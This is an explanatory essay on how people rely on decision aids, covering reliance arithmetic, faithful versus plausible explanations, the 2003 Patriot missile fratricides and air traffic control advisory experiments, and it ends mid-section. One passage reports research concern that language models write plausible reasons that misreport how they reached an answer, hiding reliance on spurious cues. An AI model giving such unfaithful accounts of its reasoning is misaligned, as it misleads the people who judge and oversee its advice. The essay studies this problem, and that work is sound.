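# Matching AI advice to human thinking in high-stakes decisions: trust, explanations and bias

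## How people use machine advice, and what it means for the two to match

A decision aid is a computer system that gives a person a recommendation, score or warning but leaves the decision to them. Doctors, judges, pilots and soldiers use such systems, often with little time to think. Researchers study whether people decide better when the advice matches their own way of thinking or comes with an explanation, or whether they just accept it more often.

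Suppose an ambulance dispatcher takes a call from a 58-year-old man who is sweating and has stomach pain. A decision aid that processes calls in real time flags a probable heart attack and recommends sending an advanced crew. Only one is free. The dispatcher thinks it sounds like food poisoning, and she has about a minute to accept or reject the advice.

### Two mental models

Her actions will depend on her mental models. A mental model is a person's working picture of how a situation or a machine behaves, used to predict what comes next. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who wrote of "small-scale models" of reality in 1943, and the theory to Johnson-Laird in the early 1980s. Mental models leave most things out, which makes them quick to use and sometimes wrong. In one of the review's examples, a person presses "clear"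 on a calculator many more times than necessary, a habit that works even though it rests on a false picture of how the calculator behaves.

The dispatcher needs a model of the task, which covers how heart attacks present, how frightened people describe them over the phone, and the consequences of sending the last crew. She also needs a model of the machine. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good model of the machine lets her predict what the system will do and know its limits. In her first week with new software, a dispatcher with twenty years' experience has an excellent model of the task but almost none of the machine. Cai, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Cognitive AI*, describe maintaining both models as a heavy burden that ordinary data-driven advice leaves on the user.

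*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 empirical studies, found that researchers use the term "mental models" inconsistently, so two studies that report on "mental models" may have measured different things.

### Three things that can match

People who say that a machine thinks like them may mean that it gives the answer they would have given, that it reaches its answer the way they would, or that it makes mistakes when they expect it to. These three kinds of match are only loosely related.

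Suppose the dispatcher had also suspected a heart attack, because of the man's age and the sweating, while the aid based its score on his address, because past calls from that estate often turned out to be cardiac. They reach the same answer for different reasons, so she will be surprised when a caller from the next street has the same symptoms and gets a low score.

Suppose the aid now uses her method. It weighs age, sweating and the site of the pain in the same order as she does, but its age threshold is 55 and hers is 60. She and the aid would then reach opposite answers for a 58-year-old man, even though their method is the same. If she also doesn't know that a bad line makes the speech software drop words, she has the wrong idea of when the aid fails.

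An aid might instead analyse the acoustics of the caller's voice, a method she doesn't understand, and tonight its answer contradicts hers. From a year of feedback, she has learnt that it does badly with callers who speak through an interpreter and well with nearly everyone else. This man is speaking for himself, so she has good grounds to follow the advice even though she disagrees with it and cannot retrace it. Knowledge of this kind can be very simple. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) cites work that taught people a system's weak spots as short rules, such as one that picks out old patients with high blood pressure.

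Two terms for matching recur in the research. Strategic conformance, a term from air traffic control, is the degree to which a decision aid's solution, and its apparent way of reaching it, match those of the individual user. Cognitive alignment means building an AI system to reason as its user would and to report that reasoning truthfully. Most systems that learn from human choices don't attempt cognitive alignment. Their designers try to predict the choice and stay agnostic about the process behind it, as Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. Several of these systems assume that people add up weighted factors, but many people interviewed about allocating kidneys used threshold rules.

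The case for cognitive alignment comes from Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who surveyed 150 people in the United States. Respondents compared three imaginary systems of equal accuracy. One could not report how it reached its output. The other two reported their reasoning truthfully, but one used reasoning that might feel foreign to people, while the other's was designed to mirror that of "a thoughtful, informed person". In 5 of 16 domains, including bail and military targeting, a statistically significant majority chose the human-like system. The wording probably favoured that system, since few people would turn down a thoughtful, informed person, and such a person need not reason like the respondent. More importantly, the survey stipulated equal accuracy, so it is evidence about what people want and can't show that they would decide better. Critics reply that trust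 should rest primarily on how well a system performs. Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria, but argue more narrowly that when stakes are high, some people and organisations may refuse to delegate to a system that isn't cognitively aligned.

### Trust, reliance and being right

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, whereas reliance is the behaviour of adopting its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of the field, warn against inferring one from the other. A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice. The second case is a risk for any machine built to match its user.

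How much people trust or rely on a decision aid doesn't show whether they make good decisions. Appropriate reliance is following the aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to use automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The hoped-for result is complementarity, in which a person and a decision aid together do better than either alone.

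Raees and Papangelis found only 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Interventions meant to improve it helped in seven, hurt in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so the results are weak evidence about surgeons or dispatchers.

### A hundred cases

Some arithmetic shows how much is at stake. Let the dispatcher face 100 yes-or-no decisions. Alone she gets 80 right. The aid gets 85 right, and on 5 cases both are wrong. That fixes the rest:

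| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher right | 70 | 10 |
| Dispatcher wrong | 15 | 5 |

She scores 85 if she always follows the aid, and 95 if she picks the right side in every disagreement. So as long as she chooses between her own answer and the aid's, a good match or a good explanation could add at most ten correct cases compared with always following the aid.

If she sides with the aid in a random share *p* of the 25 disagreements, she gets 70 + 15*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 80 + 5*p* cases right. Accepting more advice can therefore raise her total from 80 to at most 85. To do better, she has to tell the 15 disagreements in which the aid is right from the 10 in which she is right.

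We can learn little from how often someone relies on an aid, for the same reason. If she follows the aid in 15 of the 25 disagreements, she may get anywhere from 75 to 95 cases right, depending on which 15. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a starker example. If people follow two-thirds of the recommendations of an aid that is right two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can be 100% or 33.3%.

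*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a method. Its baseline is the better score of the person and the aid alone, here 85. Its benchmark is the score of an ideally rational chooser who sees the case and both recommendations. This may be well below 95, because the information on the screen may not distinguish the 10 cases where only the person is right from the 15 where only the aid is. The method then divides the shortfall from the benchmark into loss from following the aid too often or too seldom, and loss from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the benchmark does reach 95, and the dispatcher follows the aid in 10 of the 15 cases where only it is right and in 5 of the 10 where only she is. She follows it at the ideal rate, 15 out of 25, but scores 85, the same as if she had always followed it. Her whole loss comes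 from following it in the wrong cases.

They also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it depends on hindsight and can lead to contradictions. If the dispatcher follows the aid in all ten cases where only the aid is wrong, and in 13 of the 15 where only the aid is right, she scores 83. That is less than the aid scores by itself, so she seems to rely on it too little, but ten of her twelve avoidable errors come from relying on it too much.

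They remark in their paper that an explanation derived from the case and the recommendation contains no information beyond those two, so it would not change what the ideal chooser does. It can only help a hurried, imperfect reader get closer to the benchmark the ideal chooser sets.

When an aid makes errors on the same cases as its user, the user has less to gain from choosing well between their answers and less to lose from choosing badly. Suppose the dispatcher still scores 80 and the aid 85, but the dispatcher also gets all 15 of the cases the aid misses wrong. Perfect selection then yields 85, and the worst possible selection yields 80. If they share no errors, the range is 65 to 100.

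Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested how people respond to this difference. They first measured which questions people find hard in three tasks: guessing whether a face belongs to someone over 21, whether a defendant will reoffend, and whether a speed-dater wants a second date. They then built equally accurate aids that erred where most people err, where hardly anyone does, or at random, and gave each of 596 online participants advice from one of them. People rated the human-like aids as more useful, accurate and predictable. When the advice contradicted their first answer, they switched in about 43% of cases with the human-like aid and 26% with the aid that erred where hardly anyone does. In an exploratory analysis, people's accuracy rose slightly more with the aids that erred differently from people, but the gap between the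 actual and possible gains was also larger for these aids.

### Making a machine's reasoning legible

Transparency is how much of a system's workings, aims and limits its user can see. An explanation is narrower. It accompanies a single output and gives information about why the system produced that output. Designers have four main ways to provide explanations or something similar.

Developers can build a model simple enough for the dispatcher to check line by line, such as a points score or a short decision tree. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that someone still has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". A readable model may also work in a way that its user finds strange, for example by computing a weighted sum when the user thinks in thresholds.

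They can leave an opaque model as it is and compute an explanation afterwards. A heat map shades the regions of an image, or the words of a text, that most affected the model's output. A feature list ranks the facts that counted most, perhaps age first and sweating next. A counterfactual names a change that would have altered the result. For example, if the man had been 40, the model would not have advised sending an advanced crew. These methods usually explain a single decision, not the rest of the model.

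An aid can show its confidence in its advice, say 70%. This doesn't explain the advice, but it helps people decide whether to follow it, provided that advice marked 70% is right about 70% of the time. They also need to compare that figure with their own accuracy. A dispatcher who gets such calls right 60% of the time has reason to follow the aid, while one who gets 90% right has reason to overrule it. *Who Should I Trust* therefore proposes estimating both the person's and the machine's chance of being right on each case.

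Finally, a language model can write out its reasons in sentences, much as a colleague would. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) notes that such models often justify their answers unprompted, but warns that the reasons may misreport how the model reached its answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback may make this worse, since its objectives may conflict with truthful self-explanation.

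### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces the reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that people judge the steps of an explanation by how well they fit prior knowledge, whether or not the model is correct. Plausibility is therefore a kind of match between the explanation and the user's understanding of the task, and it can be just as strong when the advice is wrong.

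Users can't tell just by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that users who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Researchers have to test faithfulness instead, for example by deleting the words that a heat map marks as decisive and checking whether the output changes. Better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat map highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the maps showed how the system reached its answer. Since any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to remain unattainable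 and want researchers to measure degrees of it.

### Two worries about bias

Algorithmic bias is systematic error or unequal treatment that affects particular groups or follows an irrelevant cue. The dispatch aid that scores callers by address could be biased in both ways.

An explanation may hide such a bias. If the screen lists "age 58, sweating" when the system relied on the address, the dispatcher has less reason to look further than if the screen had shown nothing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes this point about language models, whose persuasive but unfaithful explanations can obscure a reliance on spurious correlations. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may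 be the worst case in that setting. A faithful explanation would show the dispatcher that the system relied on the address.

The other worry is that a machine made to think like its user may copy the user's bias. Keswani and colleagues describe a hiring manager who sincerely values varied educational backgrounds but in practice favours candidates from elite universities. A system trained on the manager's choices learns the same favouritism. They would rather have the system show the manager the conflict and ask whether to follow the stated principle or the habit, but they concede there is little evidence on how best to do this.

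If the aid copied the dispatcher's bias, both would be wrong in more of the hundred cases. Suppose this happens in five of the cases that only the aid got right. The aid's score drops from 85 to 80 and the best possible joint score from 95 to 90, while agreement between dispatcher and aid rises from 75 cases to 80. Standard measures of reliance would miss the damage because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person's first answer already agrees with the advice.

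## Patriot missile crews in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile crew had perhaps about a minute to accept or reject a machine's advice, as the imagined dispatcher did. The crew accepted it and killed the two men aboard a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait.

The Americans were operating Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its radar follows objects in the sky, and its software sorts each object, or track, into a class such as aircraft or ballistic missile. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and after 2003 led the Army's efforts to make its crews more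 vigilant.

### The loss of the Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair coming back from a mission over Iraq and was following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem air base. It began its descent at just under 18,000 feet.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's emissions. The criteria covered flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF ("identification friend or foe") reply. IFF is a system in which an aircraft automatically answers a coded radio query. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide.

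A symbol on the crew's screen now indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly towards them. An IFF query got no response, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news item, reports that American investigators also found that the crew had followed existing procedures.

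The sources differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers, gives less than ten seconds. Neither account includes a starting point for its figure, so the two figures may cover different periods.

The IFF query was a weaker check than it looked, because the missing reply was already one of the criteria for classifying the track as a missile. A crew who treated the missile symbol and the missing reply as separate evidence counted the same fact twice.

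All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. That code might not have saved the Tornado, whose IFF had probably lost power, but the inquiry still counted the missing code as a contributory factor. The crew could also have asked someone with a wider view of the airspace, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a better picture of the operation would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

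The crew could also have waited. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew who believed the symbol would have thought that waiting let a missile get closer.

### Four causes

The inquiry lists eight contributory factors without ranking them. Four matter most here, and the American reviews add to each.

The first is the missing identification signal. The inquiry's firmest finding is that a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the engagement. The Tornado's crew had checked their switches and did not know that the equipment had failed, because some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. So both crews were acting on a false belief about a machine that night. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in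 the war generally and in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

The classification rules were a separate problem. The British inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Broad rules were dangerous because there were far more aircraft than missiles in the sky. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, there would have been about four false missiles beside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the missile symbols would have been wrong. By Hawley's count in 2007, American Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in the war, so the only "anti-radiation missile" they engaged was the Tornado.

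Training made it less likely that anyone would question the symbol. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry accepted that this crew was fully trained, but found that the training had covered generic threats, not Iraq's weapons or false alarms. The Defense Science Board noted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system with trusting operators, but in Iraq friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one.

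Finally, the crews did not know how the system failed. This problem was separate from their training in speed, since a slow and careful crew could have had the same gap in their knowledge. Hawley's 2007 review describes a series of operational tests in which Patriot misclassified tracks. The results were not added to crew training or operating procedures, and users kept believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Hawley attributes some of this confidence to Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

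### A wrong model of the machine

The crew and the software reached the same answer. A hurried person might have used the same method, since a silent object descending towards a radar looks like a threat. But the crew lacked an accurate idea of when the software makes mistakes. People who think it never mistakes an aircraft for a missile have no reason to look for signs that it has.

Hawley calls the result automation bias, but he mostly blames the people who designed the system, wrote its procedures and trained its crews. He writes that the crews did what the Army had taught them to do.

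The display did not correct the crews' misunderstanding in time. A symbol for an anti-radiation missile gives the software's conclusion without showing how broad the rule behind it is or how often that rule has been wrong in tests. The Defense Science Board listed the displays among the features poorly suited to the war. However, Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's study of the crews, complained of their "lack of cognizance" of what was on their screens, which suggests that the screens held more information than the crews took in. Even so, a crew would have needed some reason to look for it.

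### The F/A-18

Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents.

By then, commanders had become warier of automatic fire. According to Hawley's 2017 account, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second check before anything fired. On 2 April, a Patriot missile still shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as CBS News reported at the time.

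Radar interference first produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, the officer in charge of the engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode. With a missile track on the system, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker then found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

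Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know what the order would do in that mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch, which Hawley considers unwarranted and a product of hindsight. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), a press account, reports that a military investigation traced the loss of the jet to operators at two Patriot batteries.

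### Whether there was time to know better

*Machine Failing* argues that even more experienced operators probably could not have reduced the risk substantially, because they had very little time or information to override the system's classifications. One could go further and conclude that transparency is the wrong remedy. If nobody can weigh an explanation in ten seconds, safety has to come from decisions made beforehand, such as tighter criteria and stricter rules about when a crew may fire.

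The objection seems right about explanations that appear on the screen with the alarm, but it is less convincing about knowledge the crew already have when they sit down. An operator who learnt months earlier that the software can mistake a descending aircraft for a missile, and that the lack of an IFF reply proves little, does not have to work this out during the engagement. She can have a response ready, such as calling the neighbouring battery or holding fire briefly to see whether the track changes class. The crew that shot down the Tornado might have had time for this if they really had a minute, but probably not if they had less than ten seconds. How long they had is still disputed.

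Holding fire is also risky, because a crew that doubts every symbol will sometimes wait while a real missile approaches. Patriot's record against real missiles in this war was good. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Hawley himself accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot. Crews therefore need to know the conditions in which the system tends to be wrong, which a general warning that it is fallible would not tell them.

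The people who write engagement rules also need to know how the system fails. Patriot's test results were available, but the engagement criteria stayed broad. The loss of the F/A-18 is the best evidence that new rules are not enough by themselves. Within days, commanders had adopted the kind of remedy the objection recommends, keeping launchers on standby. It failed when an officer gave an order without realising, or remembering, how the system would respond.

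*Machine Failing* itself seeks the remedy in the way the Army buys software. Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, did most of its testing with soldiers only when development was nearly complete, too late to change the basic design. Earlier trials with operators could have shown the designers that the targeting software had to adapt to the threats in a particular theatre. Software that did so would have shown crews fewer false symbols, which would have helped even a crew with ten seconds to decide.

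### What changed

The most drastic change came during the war, after the F/A-18 was lost. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The units fired nothing more in that war, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so it never became clear what harm the restriction could do. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask for permission when a ballistic missile does come, yet similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

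The British inquiry led to recommendations that aircrews confirm after take-off that their IFF responds to a query, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence wrote in May 2004 that it was implementing them.

American engineers added a setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, the system cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. This would have prevented the automatic launch that killed White, but it might not have saved the Tornado, because by the British account the crew launched that missile themselves. A consent step helps only if the operator has some basis for refusing, and Hawley warns that a heavily automated system with poorly trained operators is in effect fully automatic.

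Training has changed more slowly. Instructors now use incidents like those of 2003 and show trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. Hawley thinks perhaps the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system is not always right. But he also reports that courses have not become substantially longer, and that the Army moves people on before they become proficient. In a 2006 test of upgraded software, conditions like those behind the wartime losses were still "all-too-frequent". In 2017 he wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

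### AI-supported targeting

The Patriot inquiries examined an older kind of automation, so they cannot show how well operators in 2025 or 2026 check targets that AI systems recommend. *Machine Failing* argues that past military software is a sound starting point for understanding the risks of military AI, but none of its four case studies involves AI-supported targeting. The most relevant lesson from Patriot concerns what counts as human control. Air and missile defence systems such as Patriot have long operated under a requirement for "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody has ever clearly defined this requirement and that developers treat it as met if there is a "warm body" at the console. To show that operators check an AI system's recommendations, an inquiry would need to record how often they reject them and whether they reject the incorrect ones.

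## Air traffic controllers and advice that copies their own solutions

Air traffic control is easier to study than the Patriot crew's decision to fire at the Tornado, because researchers can give a controller the same problem many times in a simulator, and controllers usually have minutes to solve it. Several experiments have tested what happens when a decision aid recommends the solution that a controller would have chosen anyway.

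### Several safe answers to one conflict

Controllers of high-altitude traffic must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will break this rule unless someone intervenes. *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis (Westin, 2017), gives the example of aircraft A and B, which fly at the same height and speed on paths that cross at right angles. The controller can turn either aircraft to pass behind the other. Many controllers like these solutions because they need little monitoring afterwards. Others turn both aircraft slightly to share the detour. The controller could also turn B in front of A, which adds miles, or change an aircraft's speed or height.

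All of these are safe, and the best choice depends on what one wants to minimise. An algorithm may minimise fuel or distance, while controllers tend to look for robust solutions that take little effort.

Air traffic controllers' current tools warn of conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what to do, according to Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. Researchers have been trying to automate the task for more than fifty years, and they disagree about why so little of their work has reached control rooms. *Solution space path planning* (2026) attributes this to controllers' limited acceptance of the tools. Carvell and colleagues attribute much of it to researchers simplifying the task until it no longer resembles real controlling.

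Strategic conformance, the match between an aid's problem-solving style and its user's, has been proposed as a way to make users more willing to accept the aid's advice. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn include both the solution and the reasoning behind it in that style. However, the experiments matched only the solutions, and controllers had to guess at the reasoning.

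### Replays disguised as automation

When the European project MUFASA began, no software could reliably imitate an individual controller, so the researchers faked this kind of software. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, most of them early in their careers, first solved a series of two-minute traffic scenarios by hand, each with one planned conflict. The researchers had rotated the scenarios and renamed the entry and exit points so that controllers would meet the same conflict four times without recognising it.

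Two weeks later the controllers came back and used what they believed was an automated aid. Each advisory it displayed recommended a change of heading or speed, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the 512 advisories repeated the controller's own earlier solution. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict safely but differently, for example by turning the other aircraft. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

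According to Westin's thesis, controllers accepted 75.0% of the advisories that copied their own solutions and 56.6% of those that copied a colleague's. They took an average of 4.9 seconds to respond to their own solutions and 5.9 seconds to respond to their colleagues'. They also rated their agreement with each advisory from 1 to 100. Their own solutions scored 0.23 standard deviations above the average rating, and their colleagues' scored 0.23 below.

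The amount of traffic mattered about as much as the match. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. The researchers suspect that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, a high acceptance rate can reflect less checking. Less checking could also explain why controllers were a second faster with advisories that copied their own solutions, though they may instead have recognised a good answer sooner. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because every advisory solved the conflict and the controllers knew that it would.

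### Why controllers rejected themselves

The controllers also rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. TU Delft's project page *MUFASA 2* reports 61 of 256, or 23.8%. Westin's thesis gives 64 in one chapter and, in another, an acceptance rate that corresponds to 61. The thesis's total of 337 accepted advisories fits 64.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three possible reasons with fourteen Swedish controllers. Controllers might be inconsistent, so they might no longer choose the solution they chose a month earlier. They might distrust automation, or advice from anyone. Or the display might have given them too little insight into the advice.

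To measure consistency, the researchers had each controller solve a right-angle conflict four times. The number of consistent controllers depended on how the solutions were described. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Eleven were consistent under a looser description, based on whether the aircraft they turned first went behind or in front of the other. Seven of them always sent it behind, and four always sent it in front. The controllers' own accounts also did not reliably match what they did. Seven had consistently put aircraft A behind B, but in a questionnaire nobody named that as their preference, and four said they preferred to put B behind A.

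This makes "the controller's own solution" hard to define. Suppose a controller always passes one aircraft behind the other but doesn't mind which one she turns. A replay that turns aircraft A matches what she did once, but she may reject it today because B is now more convenient to turn. According to the follow-up paper, some of MUFASA's "own" solutions were also averages of a controller's repeated attempts. A controller who solves a conflict in two different ways may like neither the average nor the attempt it most resembles.

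The test of whether controllers distrust machine advice was too small to be conclusive. Five experienced controllers received advisories labelled as coming from either a human controller or a machine. They accepted 19 of 20, including those that did not match their style, and two said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. But they rated the same solutions as safer and closer to what they would have done when they thought a human had produced them. So a controller's impression that advice resembles her own thinking depends partly on whether she believes it came from a human or a machine.

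In *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016), nine trainees tried two versions of the display, one of which showed more about where the other aircraft were. They found the advice easier to understand with the fuller version but accepted no more of it. They accepted 77.8% of advisories in their own style and 66.7% of the others. This difference, two advisories out of 18, was not statistically significant.

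Inconsistency is the best-supported of the three explanations, but the researchers conclude only that it could have caused the rejections. Controllers may also have had good reason to reject their own solutions. Westin's thesis suggests that some learned between the sessions and remembered their earlier solution as a poor one. In that case, the advice copied an approach they had already given up.

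### How MAHALO built its advice

A later project, MAHALO, tried to replace the replays with machine learning and to test explanations at the same time. Westin, Borst and colleagues reported its main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (2022). They recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, but two had faulty data, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

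Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, with six scenarios shown six times each. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic, spotted conflicts and recommended heading changes. The recommendations were personal, group or optimized.

Group advice came from a neural network trained on the controllers' pooled solutions. The network processed images of a solution space diagram, a display that uses colour to show which headings would lead to a conflict. It assigned each image one of sixteen labels, such as "turn aircraft A 11 to 15 degrees". The Italian version was trained on 720 solutions and the Swedish version on 1,296, including the Italian ones.

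The team had planned to train a similar network on each controller separately, but 36 solutions per person were too few for it to learn reliably. Instead, the researchers built the personal models by hand, looking for consistent patterns in each controller's solutions. They had only six solutions to any one conflict, and most controllers varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how much space they left. In an earlier experiment with twelve novices, researchers had trained personal networks, but these made better predictions for novices who were more consistent.

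The optimized advice was calculated without regard to the controllers' habits. It came from a method that models each aircraft as attracted to its destination and repelled by other aircraft. A learning algorithm then adjusted how early to turn and how much separation to leave, to avoid conflicts with the smallest possible detour. The researchers gave this algorithm different options in Italy and Sweden. In Italy it recommended an early turn that would leave 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles between the aircraft, depending on the conflict, while in Sweden it recommended a later turn that would leave 10.7 or 10.5.

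The team crossed these three kinds of advice with three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, controllers saw a line showing the recommended heading. The middle level added the solution space diagram, and the highest added a short text with details such as how far apart the aircraft would pass. Every controller saw all nine combinations twice, once with flight paths that met at 68 degrees and once with paths that met at 134 degrees. They could accept the advice, adjust the heading or replace it with a change of height. Only the controllers in Sweden could reject it outright.

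### Mixed results

The table shows how strongly controllers agreed with each kind of advice and how far they altered the separation it would have produced.

| Conflict | Separation under optimized advice | Agreement | Average change to the separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimized rated above personal and group | Optimized 0.54, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 | No significant overall difference | No significant difference |
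| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 | Personal and optimized rated above group | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimized 2.02 |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 | Personal and group rated above optimized | Larger for optimized than for personal or group |

Personal advice generally did well in Sweden, but optimized advice did best in one of the two Italian conflicts. In that conflict, controllers rated the optimized advice as more similar to their own preferred solution than the personal advice, which was made to imitate them. This difference was statistically significant at the lowest level of transparency.

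The researchers suggest that the models may explain this pattern. The personal models were based on few examples, and the optimized advice differed from most of them. In Italy it came earlier and left less space between the aircraft, while in Sweden it came later and left more space.

Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure. In the 134-degree conflict in Italy, however, controllers agreed more with group advice and less with personal and optimized advice as they saw more information.

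### When an explanation exposes a disagreement

Westin and colleagues expected transparency to make controllers more favourable to the advice, but it sometimes made them less so. They attribute this to the added information, which showed controllers how much separation the advice would produce and let them compare it with the separation they preferred.

A controller in Sweden might prefer to leave 7 nautical miles between aircraft, when 5 are required. The optimized advice would leave 10.5. If she sees only a line on the radar, she has to estimate the distance, and she may accept a turn that looks safe. If the advice includes text giving the distance, she learns that the aircraft will pass 3.5 miles farther apart than she wants, which requires a longer detour. She can then reduce the turn to shorten the distance. A colleague who prefers 10 miles sees a difference of only half a mile in the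 same text, so he has less reason to change anything. The explanation makes her less likely to accept the advice and him more likely, so an average over the two may show no effect.

To look for this pattern, the researchers split the controllers in each country into two halves by how close their usual separation was to that of the optimized advice. In the 134-degree conflict in Italy, at the highest level of transparency, the closer half typically left the separation unchanged, while the farther half changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. In the Swedish version, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 miles. Subtracting 3.24 from 10.5 leaves about 7.3 miles, close to what the imagined controller wanted.

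These figures are stronger evidence that controllers move advice towards their own preferences than that explanations prompt them to do so. The two halves also differed in the same direction at the lower levels of transparency, though not significantly. The farther half tended to alter the advice more as transparency increased, but the researchers list the 134-degree conflict in Sweden as an exception.

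The researchers also came up with the split after collecting the data. They report eleven significant differences between the halves, one of them in the opposite direction from the one expected. With seven measures, four conflicts and three levels of transparency, there were 84 possible comparisons. If the team made them all, chance alone would produce about four significant results. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence would be much stronger if researchers predicted it and then found it in a new experiment.

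If the explanation is right, lower acceptance doesn't necessarily count against transparency. Westin and colleagues argue that transparency is meant to help people judge whether a solution suits the situation, and that better understanding may well lead them to disagree. But the experiment can't show that the controllers' changes improved anything, because seven miles saves distance, 10.5 gives more room for error, and both meet the rule.

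### Whether personalization helped

Westin and colleagues conclude that their study "has demonstrated" that personalization makes an advisory system more acceptable and easier to work with, but their results support a weaker claim.

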